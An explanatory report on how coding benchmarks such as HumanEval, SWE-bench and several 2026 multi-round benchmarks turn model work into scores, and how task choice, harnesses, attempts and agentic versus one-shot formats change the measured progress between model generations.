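# How benchmark design changes the measured progress of AI coding models

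## How does a coding benchmark turn a model's work into a score?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. These are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, including much of the world's public code, and write text or code in reply to a request. A program usually checks the model's answer to each task, and the score is the percentage of tasks the model got right. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model. Readers then compare the scores of a company's successive releases, or model generations, and treat the increase as a measure of progress.

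The measured rise in scores depends partly on the models and partly on choices by the people who built and ran the test. Two widely used benchmarks, HumanEval from 2021 and SWE-bench from 2023, show where these choices are made.

### A HumanEval problem

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval to test Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. The benchmark has 164 problems in the programming language Python. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function, a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result, and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. The model has to write the rest of the function. In one of the easiest problems, the function is called `incr_list` and should return a list with every element increased by 1. The problem includes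 two worked examples, one of which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. The model can solve it with a single line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`.

The evaluation software stops the model as soon as it starts on something else, such as a second function. It then runs the finished function in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage. There it checks the function with unit tests, small programs that each call the function with a chosen input and compare the output with the correct one. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a problem counts as solved only if all of its tests pass, with no partial credit. The largest Codex model solved `incr_list` about 90% of the time, a problem about adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list 17% of the time, and one about unscrambling a string 0.5% of the time. Across all 164 problems, it scored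 28.8% in 2021 with a single attempt at each, while the general-purpose GPT-3 scored 0%.

HumanEval is a one-shot evaluation: the model writes its answer once, without running the code or seeing the result.

Earlier benchmarks mostly compared the text of an answer with the text of a known correct one. But two programs can look quite different and do the same thing, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap. Running the code against tests avoids this problem, but tests only check the inputs that somebody thought to include. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that adding tests to the HumanEval problems lowered the same models' success rates for a single attempt by up to 19.3%.

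Chen and colleagues wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, the site where programmers share their code, and GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises. The presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data is called contamination. A model trained on a solution may reproduce it from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on a new problem.

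### A SWE-bench issue

Professional programmers seldom write isolated one-line functions, so *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the history of real projects. On GitHub, a project's code is kept in a repository. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue, and programmers respond with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change, and dropped any change that did not make at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

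Each task is based on a human-written change, which serves as its reference solution and is also known in the SWE-bench literature as the gold patch. On average, it changes about 33 lines in a codebase of about 438,000.

One task comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) and includes the few lines of code that trigger the crash, along with the error message. The model receives this report and a copy of the repository from before a human fixed the bug. It must return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The grading software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it; the one for this issue checks that `kernS` handles the reported expression correctly. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human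 fix, and they check that the model's patch doesn't break something else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which uses the sympy issue as an example of a well-made task, stresses that the model sees neither group. Tests withheld in this way are called hidden tests, and the task counts as resolved only if they all pass.

A nearly correct patch can still get no credit. Jimenez and colleagues describe an issue in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, about how one heading is formatted when a certain setting is on. A model found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. One hidden test ran the code with the setting off and failed, so the patch scored zero.

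The first SWE-bench scores were also based on a single attempt at each issue. No model in 2023 could take in a whole repository, so a search program picked out files that seemed relevant and the model wrote a patch from them. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. More than half of its patches were formatted so badly that the software could not apply them.

Most later results come from agentic evaluation, in which the model works in a loop, reading files, running commands, checking the results and revising its code before it submits. On the sympy issue, an agent could run the user's lines, see them crash, search the repository for `kernS`, edit it and run the lines again. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*, argue that models which reply only once struggle with work that spans several files or needs debugging,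 because they cannot check and correct their own code. The loop requires a harness, which many authors call a scaffold. This is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the loop and sets its limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it the "agent harness" to distinguish it from the "evaluation harness", which supplies the tasks and collects the grades.

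### What a designer can vary

The first step is choosing the tasks. In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 of the original tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. It became the most quoted version of SWE-bench, but OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, largely because of contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Evaluators don't always run all 500 tasks. According to *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 for two of its models because of technical problems with the rest. Epoch AI uses 484 when it runs the benchmark itself.

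Tasks also differ in length, measured by the time a skilled person needs to finish them. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that screeners thought an experienced engineer could finish 39% of the benchmark's 500 tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. They estimated that only three tasks would take more than four hours. Some researchers report progress as a task length instead of a percentage, usually the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which they predict a model will succeed half the time.

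The score also depends on the information that comes with a task. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human programmer had edited, instead of files retrieved by a search program, its score rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. They added that this setting is less realistic, since an engineer does not know in advance where the fault is.

The number of attempts can affect the score even more. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt passes, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Researchers estimate pass@k with a formula from a larger batch of attempts. The Codex model that solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt solved 70.2% with a hundred. The higher score is relevant to somebody who has tests to pick out a working answer, while pass@1 is more relevant to a programmer who wants one suggestion.

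The harness provides the model's tools, and a better harness can raise a score without any change to the model. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 easier tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. The SWE-bench leaderboard accepts every kind of system, including some that make several attempts and review them before submitting. The SWE-bench site also has a separate view for comparing the models themselves, in which every model works in the same simple harness.

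A harness also sets limits on steps, time, money or computer memory, as well as the reasoning effort, which is how much computation a model uses before and between its actions. Some limits are accidental. When engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work such as building the core of the Linux operating system from source, up to 6% of tasks failed because of faults in their computing cluster. Most of these failures were unrelated to the model's ability. The engineers' system had been shutting down any task that exceeded its memory or processor allowance, even for a moment.

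Anthropic's guide says a benchmark can grade code with tests, a second language model or expert reviewers. Tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. A language model can judge code against written criteria, which suits open-ended tasks, but its judgements vary from run to run and need to be checked against human ones. Expert reviewers give the most trusted judgements but cost the most.

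The last step is to combine the test results into a score. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave an agent five tasks from SWE-bench Verified and scored its work in two ways. On average, its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests. Under the usual rule, which counts a task only if all its tests pass, the agent resolved one of the five tasks, or 20%. Five tasks are far too few to rate the agent, but the two scores would differ for the same reason on five hundred, because a patch that repairs nothing will still pass most of the pass-to-pass tests, which already passed before the code was changed.

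### What a rising score can support

Suppose a company's new model scores 70% on a benchmark where its predecessor scored 50%. Readers may conclude that the new model does better on these tasks, that it is a better programmer, or that AI as a whole has advanced. Journalists, companies and researchers often shift from one of these conclusions to another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that most researchers report benchmark results as if a score and a capability were the same thing.

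The claim that one model did better than another on these particular tasks needs the least evidence. It holds if both models faced the same tasks under the same conditions and the difference is too large to be luck. Many benchmark papers do not check whether luck could explain the difference. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

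Calling the new model a better programmer also requires evidence that the tasks represent programming. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Just over half of the benchmarks in the review came with any evidence of it. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified represent only part of programming. Brand and Denain point out that nearly half of them come from one project, the web framework Django, and that 87% are bug fixes. Software engineers also design systems, add features and work from vague requests. In Brand and Denain's view, a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on its own, a useful skill but much narrower than programming. Contamination weakens the claim that a model is a better programmer more than it weakens the previous one, because a model that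 remembers the answers does perform better on these tasks but may be no better at anything else.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Any set of observations fits several generalisations that agree on every case so far but make different predictions about the next one. For example, "good at repairing well-known Python projects" and "good at programming" fit the same SWE-bench scores equally well. Adding more tasks of the same kind will not show which description is correct, though a different kind of task might.

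A coding score bears only indirectly on whether AI as a whole has advanced, because that claim also covers other fields and other companies' models. Progress in code may well go along with progress in mathematics or law, but that needs its own evidence. Reynolds adds that such evidence does not simply accumulate. One study may show that a model resolves more issues, and another that lawyers work faster with a product built on a similar model. Both can be right without the first supporting the second, because the systems, tasks and outcomes differ.

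Even when a claim is well supported, the gap between scores by itself is a poor measure of how large the advance is. The table shows two invented benchmarks of 1,000 tasks each. Both have clear tasks, fair tests and no contamination, and the same two models are run on both under the same conditions.

| Invented benchmark | Older model | Newer model | Gap | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | 97% | 99% | 2 points | 30, then 10 |
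| Repairs in large repositories | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 750, then 500 |

Which benchmark shows more progress depends on the measure. Progress might seem stalled from the scores in the first row alone and rapid from those in the second. Yet the newer model eliminated two thirds of its predecessor's failures on the short functions and only one third on the repairs. The two gains are practically equal when measured by the odds of success, which roughly tripled on both benchmarks, from about 32:1 to 99:1 on the functions and from 1:3 to 1:1 on the repairs.

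Short-function tasks are close to saturation, meaning that scores are so near the highest attainable that the test no longer separates strong models. Benchmarks now saturate quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. One speaker in Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that most benchmarks stay useful for a matter of months.

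*A benchmark is a sensor* gives a simple mathematical picture of the effect, which takes its form from an index that Epoch AI uses to place many benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that determines how wide a range of models the benchmark can distinguish. The curve is S-shaped, almost flat where the tasks are far too hard or far too easy for a model and steepest where C equals D and the model scores 50%. With a slope of 1, the same capability gain of 1.1 units produces both rows of the table.

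Scores are also less informative at the flat ends. In the post's worked example, on a very hard mathematics benchmark, a score of 50% places a model on Epoch AI's index to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% places it only to within about 4. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the example assumes equal noise everywhere and real scores vary less near the ends. But designers still face a trade-off. A thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models, but only while the models stay near that level. Spreading the same number of questions from easy to hard keeps the benchmark useful for more generations of models but measures each generation less precisely.

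## Do one-shot and agentic tests show the same gains between generations?

One-shot tests, which take a single answer, and agentic tests, which let the model work in a loop, often show different gains between generations. The gains can differ greatly in size, and sometimes a new model does better on one test and worse on the other. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because small differences in reliability compound over a long task. The rest comes from the skills each format requires. An agent has to find the right file and react to a failed test, and a new model may improve at these more or less than at writing a correct function.

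### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If p is the same at every step and does not depend on earlier steps, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ. The table applies this formula to an older model that gets 99% of steps right and a newer one that gets 99.5% right.

| Steps in the task | Older model (p = 0.99) | Newer model (p = 0.995) | Gap |
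|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 24.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 0.7 points |

The half-point improvement is almost invisible on a one-step test such as HumanEval, where it amounts to less than one of the 164 problems. On a 100-step task, the same improvement raises the score from about 37% to about 61%. The gap peaks at 25 points for tasks of about 138 steps, then narrows because neither model finishes much longer tasks. However, the one-step improvement eliminates a larger share of failures, 50% compared with 38% on the 100-step task.

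Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model completes with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps for the older model and 138 for the newer one. Halving the error rate again would add only a quarter of a percentage point to the one-step score but would double the task length, to about 277 steps. They conclude that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress seem to slow while the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast.

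To isolate this effect, they gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to common five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn, so their scores on a one-step test would have been nearly equal. But the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than the smaller ones, and even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

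In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to software tasks, measuring their length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. A constant chance of failure per minute fitted the agents' results reasonably well. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

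### Uneven steps, clustered errors and repairs

Some steps of a real task are harder than others. Fixing a bug may take forty routine commands and one difficult judgement about the cause. If a model never fails at the routine commands and gets the judgement right 37% of the time, it completes 37% of such tasks, and only better judgement will raise that rate.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, which can shrink the gap between generations. Suppose the older model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of the tasks and 98.1% on the other half, which still averages 99%. It then completes 53% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if all tasks were equally hard. A newer model with half the error rate on both kinds completes 67%, compared with 61%. The gap is 14 points instead of 24, although the average improvement per step is the same.

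Such a mixture also makes it hard to tell whether the failure rate changes during a task. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success rates used in that analysis cannot establish this. As task length increases, easier tasks make up a growing share of the successes, so the failure rate can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task.

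Zhao therefore compared accuracy on the same steps in shorter and longer versions of a task. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps lowered that accuracy. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the longer version's prompt. A score on isolated steps may thus overstate how reliably a model performs the same steps in a long task.

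Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The higher that share, the less accurate the model was on the hundredth turn, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, which write out their working before they answer, were not affected.

At the same average error rate, a model is more likely to finish a run without errors if its errors are clustered, because they fall in fewer runs. If both models' errors always came in groups of four, the older model would complete 78% of 100-step tasks and the newer model 88%, so the gap would shrink to 10 points.

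For coding, the most important assumption is that no error can be repaired, but an agent can run its code, see it fail and try again. If it repairs a share r of its mistakes, each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.5, this is 0.995, which raises the older model's success rate on the 100-step task from 37% to 61%. Repairing half its mistakes therefore helps as much as making half as many. Its one-shot score stays at 99% because a one-shot test gives it no chance to repair mistakes. A new generation that improved only at debugging would score the same on a one-shot test but much higher on an agentic one.

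*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) provides some evidence that models have become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that failed. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, read a sample of failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and by a later model. The sample was small, at 63 runs, and their judgement was qualitative.

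### The same tasks in two formats

SWE-bench provides an early comparison of the two formats on the same tasks. Its original setup was one-shot. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) let two models work on the same 2,294 issues in a loop, with commands for searching the repository, viewing and editing files, and running tests.

| Model | One-shot | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% |
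| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% |

Claude 3 Opus resolved almost three times as many issues as GPT-4 Turbo in the one-shot setup, but fewer than GPT-4 Turbo in the agentic loop. Switching from the one-shot setup to the loop also raised Claude 3 Opus's score by almost seven percentage points, more than its one-shot lead of less than two points over its predecessor, Claude 2.

The one-shot scores were low partly for reasons unrelated to programming skill. A search program picked the files the model saw, and at one of the length limits that Jimenez and colleagues tested, it missed every file that needed editing for almost half of the issues. A model that answers only once cannot look for the missing files. The grading software could apply 47% of Claude 3 Opus's patches but only 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Claude's one-shot lead may therefore come partly from being better at the patch format, which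 matters less for an agent that edits files directly.

The loop accounts for much of the rise. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67% one-shot, 11% in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18% in a loop with tools that Yang and colleagues designed for language models. Those tools include an editor that rejects edits with syntax errors and prompts the model to try again, a simple form of assisted repair.

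In *Lita*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to newer models and three benchmarks. They used a deliberately simple harness, also called Lita, with a file editor, a command line, a search tool and tools for recording thoughts and plans. They rewrote every task as a prompt with the same four parts: the files at the start, the job, the files expected at the end, and a way for the model to check its work. This turns a HumanEval problem into a file that the model can edit, run and correct.

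On HumanEval, allowing up to 30 turns instead of one nearly erased the differences between three of the stronger models. With one turn, GPT-4.1 scored 84.8%, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 94.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 95.7%. With the extra turns, all three scored between 97.6% and 100%. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gained little or nothing, finishing at 43.6% and 16.7%. Extra turns on an easy benchmark push strong models towards the maximum score, but a weak model may not be able to use them.

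The second benchmark, Polyglot, from the makers of the coding tool Aider, has exercises in several programming languages. Dai and colleagues recorded the score after the first two runs of the tests, which is close to a one-shot result, and again after 50 turns. The third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had a limit of 100 turns.

| Model | Polyglot, two test runs | Polyglot, 50 turns | SWE-bench Verified |
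|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.7% | 81.1% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 | 85.1% | 96.0% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4% | 98.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.9% | 97.8% | 62.0% |

GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 shrank from 37 points to 15 as the number of turns grew. Most of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since GPT-5's odds of success were about six times GPT-4.1's at both stages.

Of the two Claude models, the newer one, Claude Sonnet 4, was 41.5 points behind its predecessor after two test runs, but level with it after 50 turns and nine points ahead on SWE-bench Verified. The early result is weak evidence of whether Claude Sonnet 4 can write the code, because in Aider's own workflow, which guides the model through fixed stages, it scored 56.4% after two tests, close to the older model's 60.4%. Dai and colleagues observe that strong models in a free loop sometimes fail at the first step and recover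 later. They argue that the final result better reflects real use, in which an agent can keep trying until it succeeds.

The nine-point gain is approximate. Each SWE-bench score is the best of four runs, and another table in the paper lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 64.9%.

A model can also score lower in a loop than when it answers directly. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a test in which models write a single method for the web framework Django. In a loop, an open model trained for use with SWE-agent had to find and open the files itself, and it needed up to 75 steps to match its score from answering directly. With a limit of ten steps, it usually ran out before finishing. When it answered directly, it did no better than the model it was built from, so its training for agentic work had not carried over to this one-shot task.

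### Three generations of DeepSeek models

HumanEval is no longer a useful one-shot test for comparing generations of leading models because it doesn't separate the best ones. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), leading models scored above 90% by 2024, up from Codex's 28.8% in 2021. Many developers have since reported scores on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming-contest problems. Evaluators can guard against contamination by using only problems published after a model's training data was collected. The version described as the latest in the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, so it offers little of this protection for models trained since.

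The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough results to compare one-shot and agentic tests over three changes of model. In the table, SWE-bench Verified is the agentic test and the others are one-shot. The last column shows the newer model's odds of success divided by the older model's.

| Change of model | Test | Older | Newer | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 to R1 | LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 65.9% | +29.7 | 3.4 |
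| V3 to R1 | SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | +7.2 | 1.3 |
| R1 to V3.2 | LiveCodeBench | 65.9% | 83.3% | +17.4 | 2.6 |
| R1 to V3.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 73.1% | +23.9 | 2.8 |
| V3.2 to V4-Pro | HumanEval (base models) | 62.8% | 76.8% | +14.0 | 2.0 |
| V3.2 to V4-Pro | BigCodeBench (base models) | 63.9% | 59.2% | −4.7 | 0.8 |
| V3.2 to V4-Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 73.1% | 80.6% | +7.5 | 1.5 |

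*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports results for R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Its one-shot gain over V3 was four times its gain on SWE-bench Verified, the opposite of what the repeated-steps arithmetic suggests. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, showed the same pattern. It scored 30.5 points higher than GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench and 10.1 points higher on SWE-bench Verified.

Contest problems suit reasoning models because the problem statement contains everything needed, and success depends on working out a correct method before writing the code. The model submits one answer, but it may work through and check many steps first. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that V3.2 produced about 16,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per LiveCodeBench problem. In the number-adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues, V3 could not chain more than about six additions when it had to answer at once, while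 R1, which reasons before answering, managed more than 100.

Repairing a repository takes other skills as well, and DeepSeek's researchers attributed R1's modest results on engineering tasks to a shortage of relevant training data. They also ran SWE-bench Verified through Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of stages and leaves it less freedom than an agent has. This may have limited the gain.

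Between R1 and V3.2, the larger gain was on SWE-bench Verified. By then DeepSeek had trained its model on almost 25,000 agentic coding tasks taken from GitHub. This reversal is weaker evidence than the V3-to-R1 result because the odds of success rose by similar factors on both tests. V3.2 was also tested with a different SWE-bench harness and on a different set of LiveCodeBench problems, which ran to April 2025, three months after R1's release.

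The one-shot tests give conflicting results for the step from V3.2 to V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the base models, which have not yet had the final training that turns them into assistants and agents, under identical settings. The newer model scored 14 points higher on HumanEval but almost five points lower on BigCodeBench, another set of function-writing tasks. The SWE-bench Verified scores are for the finished models, and V4-Pro's comes from *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which lists the highest score reported for each model. These figures therefore can't show whether one-shot or agentic tests registered more progress, but they do show that a new generation can appear better or worse depending on the one-shot test used.

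Rival models from the same period can also rank differently on one-shot and agentic tests. Among the six models compared in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score on LiveCodeBench, the one-shot test, at 64.0% against 84.5% for GPT-5. It had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, the agentic test, at 77.2% against 74.9%. The six models' scores were also more spread out on LiveCodeBench, with a range of almost 27 points compared with less than eight on SWE-bench Verified.

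*APTBench* (2025) finds that, across a set of models, scores on general benchmarks, including EvalPlus (HumanEval with extra tests), correlate only weakly, and mostly negatively, with scores on agentic ones. Saturation may explain some of this, since a test cannot predict much when all strong models score alike on it. But the results from DeepSeek and Anthropic are consistent with this finding, and those tests were far from saturated, so a large one-shot gain is poor evidence of a large agentic one.

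Agentic tests also saturate. By August 2026, *Apodex 1.1* listed a top SWE-bench Verified score of 92.2%, for Claude Opus 5. Top HumanEval scores were about that high in 2024.

### What one-shot tests still measure well

One-shot tests are still much cheaper to run than agentic ones. On SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo cost an average of $0.13 per issue one-shot and $1.59 with SWE-agent. Harder tasks cost more. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), where models build complete web applications, the best model averaged $11.91 and 76 minutes. Running Claude Opus 4 on SWE-bench Verified with Lita, a harness designed to be economical, cost over $7,400.

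One-shot tests can also measure performance more precisely because they are cheap to repeat. According to *Beyond Pass@k*, drawing 10 or 20 independent answers to a short function problem is cheap and fast. Repeated answers show how often a model succeeds as well as whether it can. Few evaluators can afford to repeat a long agentic run that often, so a small gain between generations is harder to tell from luck.

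One-shot tests also better separate the model's performance from that of its tools. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise current coding benchmarks for treating a model and its harness as one thing, but accept that short, self-contained problems correctly target the model. If a new model scores higher on such problems under the same settings, better tools cannot explain the gain. Developers can also compare base models this way, as DeepSeek did, long before the models are ready to work as agents.

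An agent cut off after one turn is a poor substitute for a true one-shot test, because its score can still depend on the harness. GPT-4.1's one-turn score on HumanEval was 84.8% in Lita and 94.5% in OpenHands, another agent harness. One-shot scores can also depend on how much a model reasons. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 trained with looser limits on reasoning length, scored 88.7% on LiveCodeBench against 83.3% for the standard model, and used about 27,000 tokens per problem instead of 16,000. Part of a one-shot gain between generations can therefore come from longer reasoning, which evaluators can check for by reporting token counts next to scores.

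## What changes when an agent must keep building on its own code?

In most agentic tests, the model makes one change to code that people wrote. The next task starts from another human-written codebase, so a poor decision in one task cannot affect the next. But when developers use an agent on the same project for weeks, it has to build on its own earlier code. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore give the agent a series of requests and keep its code from one to the next.

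Models score far lower on a whole series of requests than on single requests. Much of the drop would occur even if every request were equally hard, because a longer series gives the agent more chances to fail, but mistakes the agent doesn't notice also make later requests harder. In most available comparisons, newer models have improved more on series than on single requests.

### How an early decision affects later scores

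*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five stages, called checkpoints. At the first, the agent builds a command-line tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple text patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The tests at the first checkpoint do not measure how easily the code can be extended to other languages. An agent can pass them all with Python-specific logic throughout its code, but it then faces large rewrites at the second and fifth checkpoints, whereas an agent that keeps the language-specific parts separate only has to add to them.

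SlopCodeBench has 36 such problems, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts from an empty folder and receives only a description of the program's external behavior, so it has to choose the internal design itself. At each later checkpoint, it has its own code but no record of the earlier conversation.

Orlanski and colleagues scored 15 models in several ways. Under the strict score, a checkpoint counts only if all its tests pass, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score, 14.8%, and an isolated score of 28.1%. In nearly half of the checkpoints where its new features worked, at least one test from an earlier checkpoint failed.

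The scores are low partly because the hidden tests cover unusual cases that the agent has to infer from the description. GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of checkpoints when scored only on behaviour that the description states or shows.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured two kinds of decline in the code itself. Erosion is the concentration of complexity in a few functions. They give each function a weight:

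weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, so each added condition raises it. Erosion is the share of the total weight that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
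| Agents' code, all checkpoints | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 473 open-source Python repositories | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human repositories' histories. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to its main function instead of moving logic into helper functions, and the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

The comparison with human code is rough because the agents were writing new programs, while the human repositories include mature projects with many contributors. A checkpoint also usually adds more than a single human commit. The measures are automatic and may not match a maintainer's judgement.

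It is also unclear whether the decline in quality lowered the agents' scores. When Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid verbose and over-engineered code, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The three models' strict scores fell by an average of 2.4 points. Cleaner code therefore did not visibly improve scores within the three to eight checkpoints of these problems, though it might in a longer project.

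### The same round on correct code and on the agent's own code

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that SlopCodeBench lacks, in which the agent receives a correct codebase at each checkpoint. Its 26 tasks have 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 in total. In one task, the agent builds a data-processing tool over 15 rounds. Round 5 changes how the tool computes and stores its checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. Round 10 renames the field that holds them. An agent that left some old checksum files behind in round 5 could rename the field correctly and still fail, because the tests cover every requirement still in force.

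The benchmark has two main measures:

- **SR**, the single-round score, starts each round from correct code. The software first applies the reference solutions for all earlier rounds, and the agent then makes one attempt. SR is the percentage of the 227 rounds that it passes.
- **MT@4**, the multi-turn score, keeps the agent's own code and conversation from round to round. The agent makes four separate attempts at each task, and each attempt ends at its first failed round. A round counts as passed if at least one attempt reached and passed it. If the best attempt at a ten-round task fails in round 5, the task scores 40%. MT@4 is the average over the 26 tasks.

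SR was 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4 for 12 of the 13 models, even though MT@4 allows four attempts and SR only one. The table shows the four models with the highest MT@4.

| Model | SR | MT@4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% | 34.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 36.2% | 27.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best single-round score but came third in persistent work. Its SR lead over Opus 4.7 is only about five rounds, so the order at the top of that column could easily be due to chance. The ten-point difference between them in MT@4 is larger, though it is based on 26 tasks.

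Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the state of the agent's accumulated code. Later instructions were no harder in themselves, since average SR stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8. But the rule that ends an attempt at its first failure also lowers MT@4. Suppose a model passes 75% of rounds no matter whose code it starts from. On a nine-round task, about the average length, its expected MT@4 would be 65% if its four attempts failed independently and only 31% if they always failed at the same round. The rule alone could produce a gap of 10 to 44 points, so the observed gaps don't show how much the inherited code hurt performance.

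Shen and colleagues chose this rule because results after a failure are hard to interpret. A model may fail the next round because the request is difficult or because the code was already broken. Separating these causes requires running the same request on both working and broken code.

### Human code, verified agent code and unverified agent code

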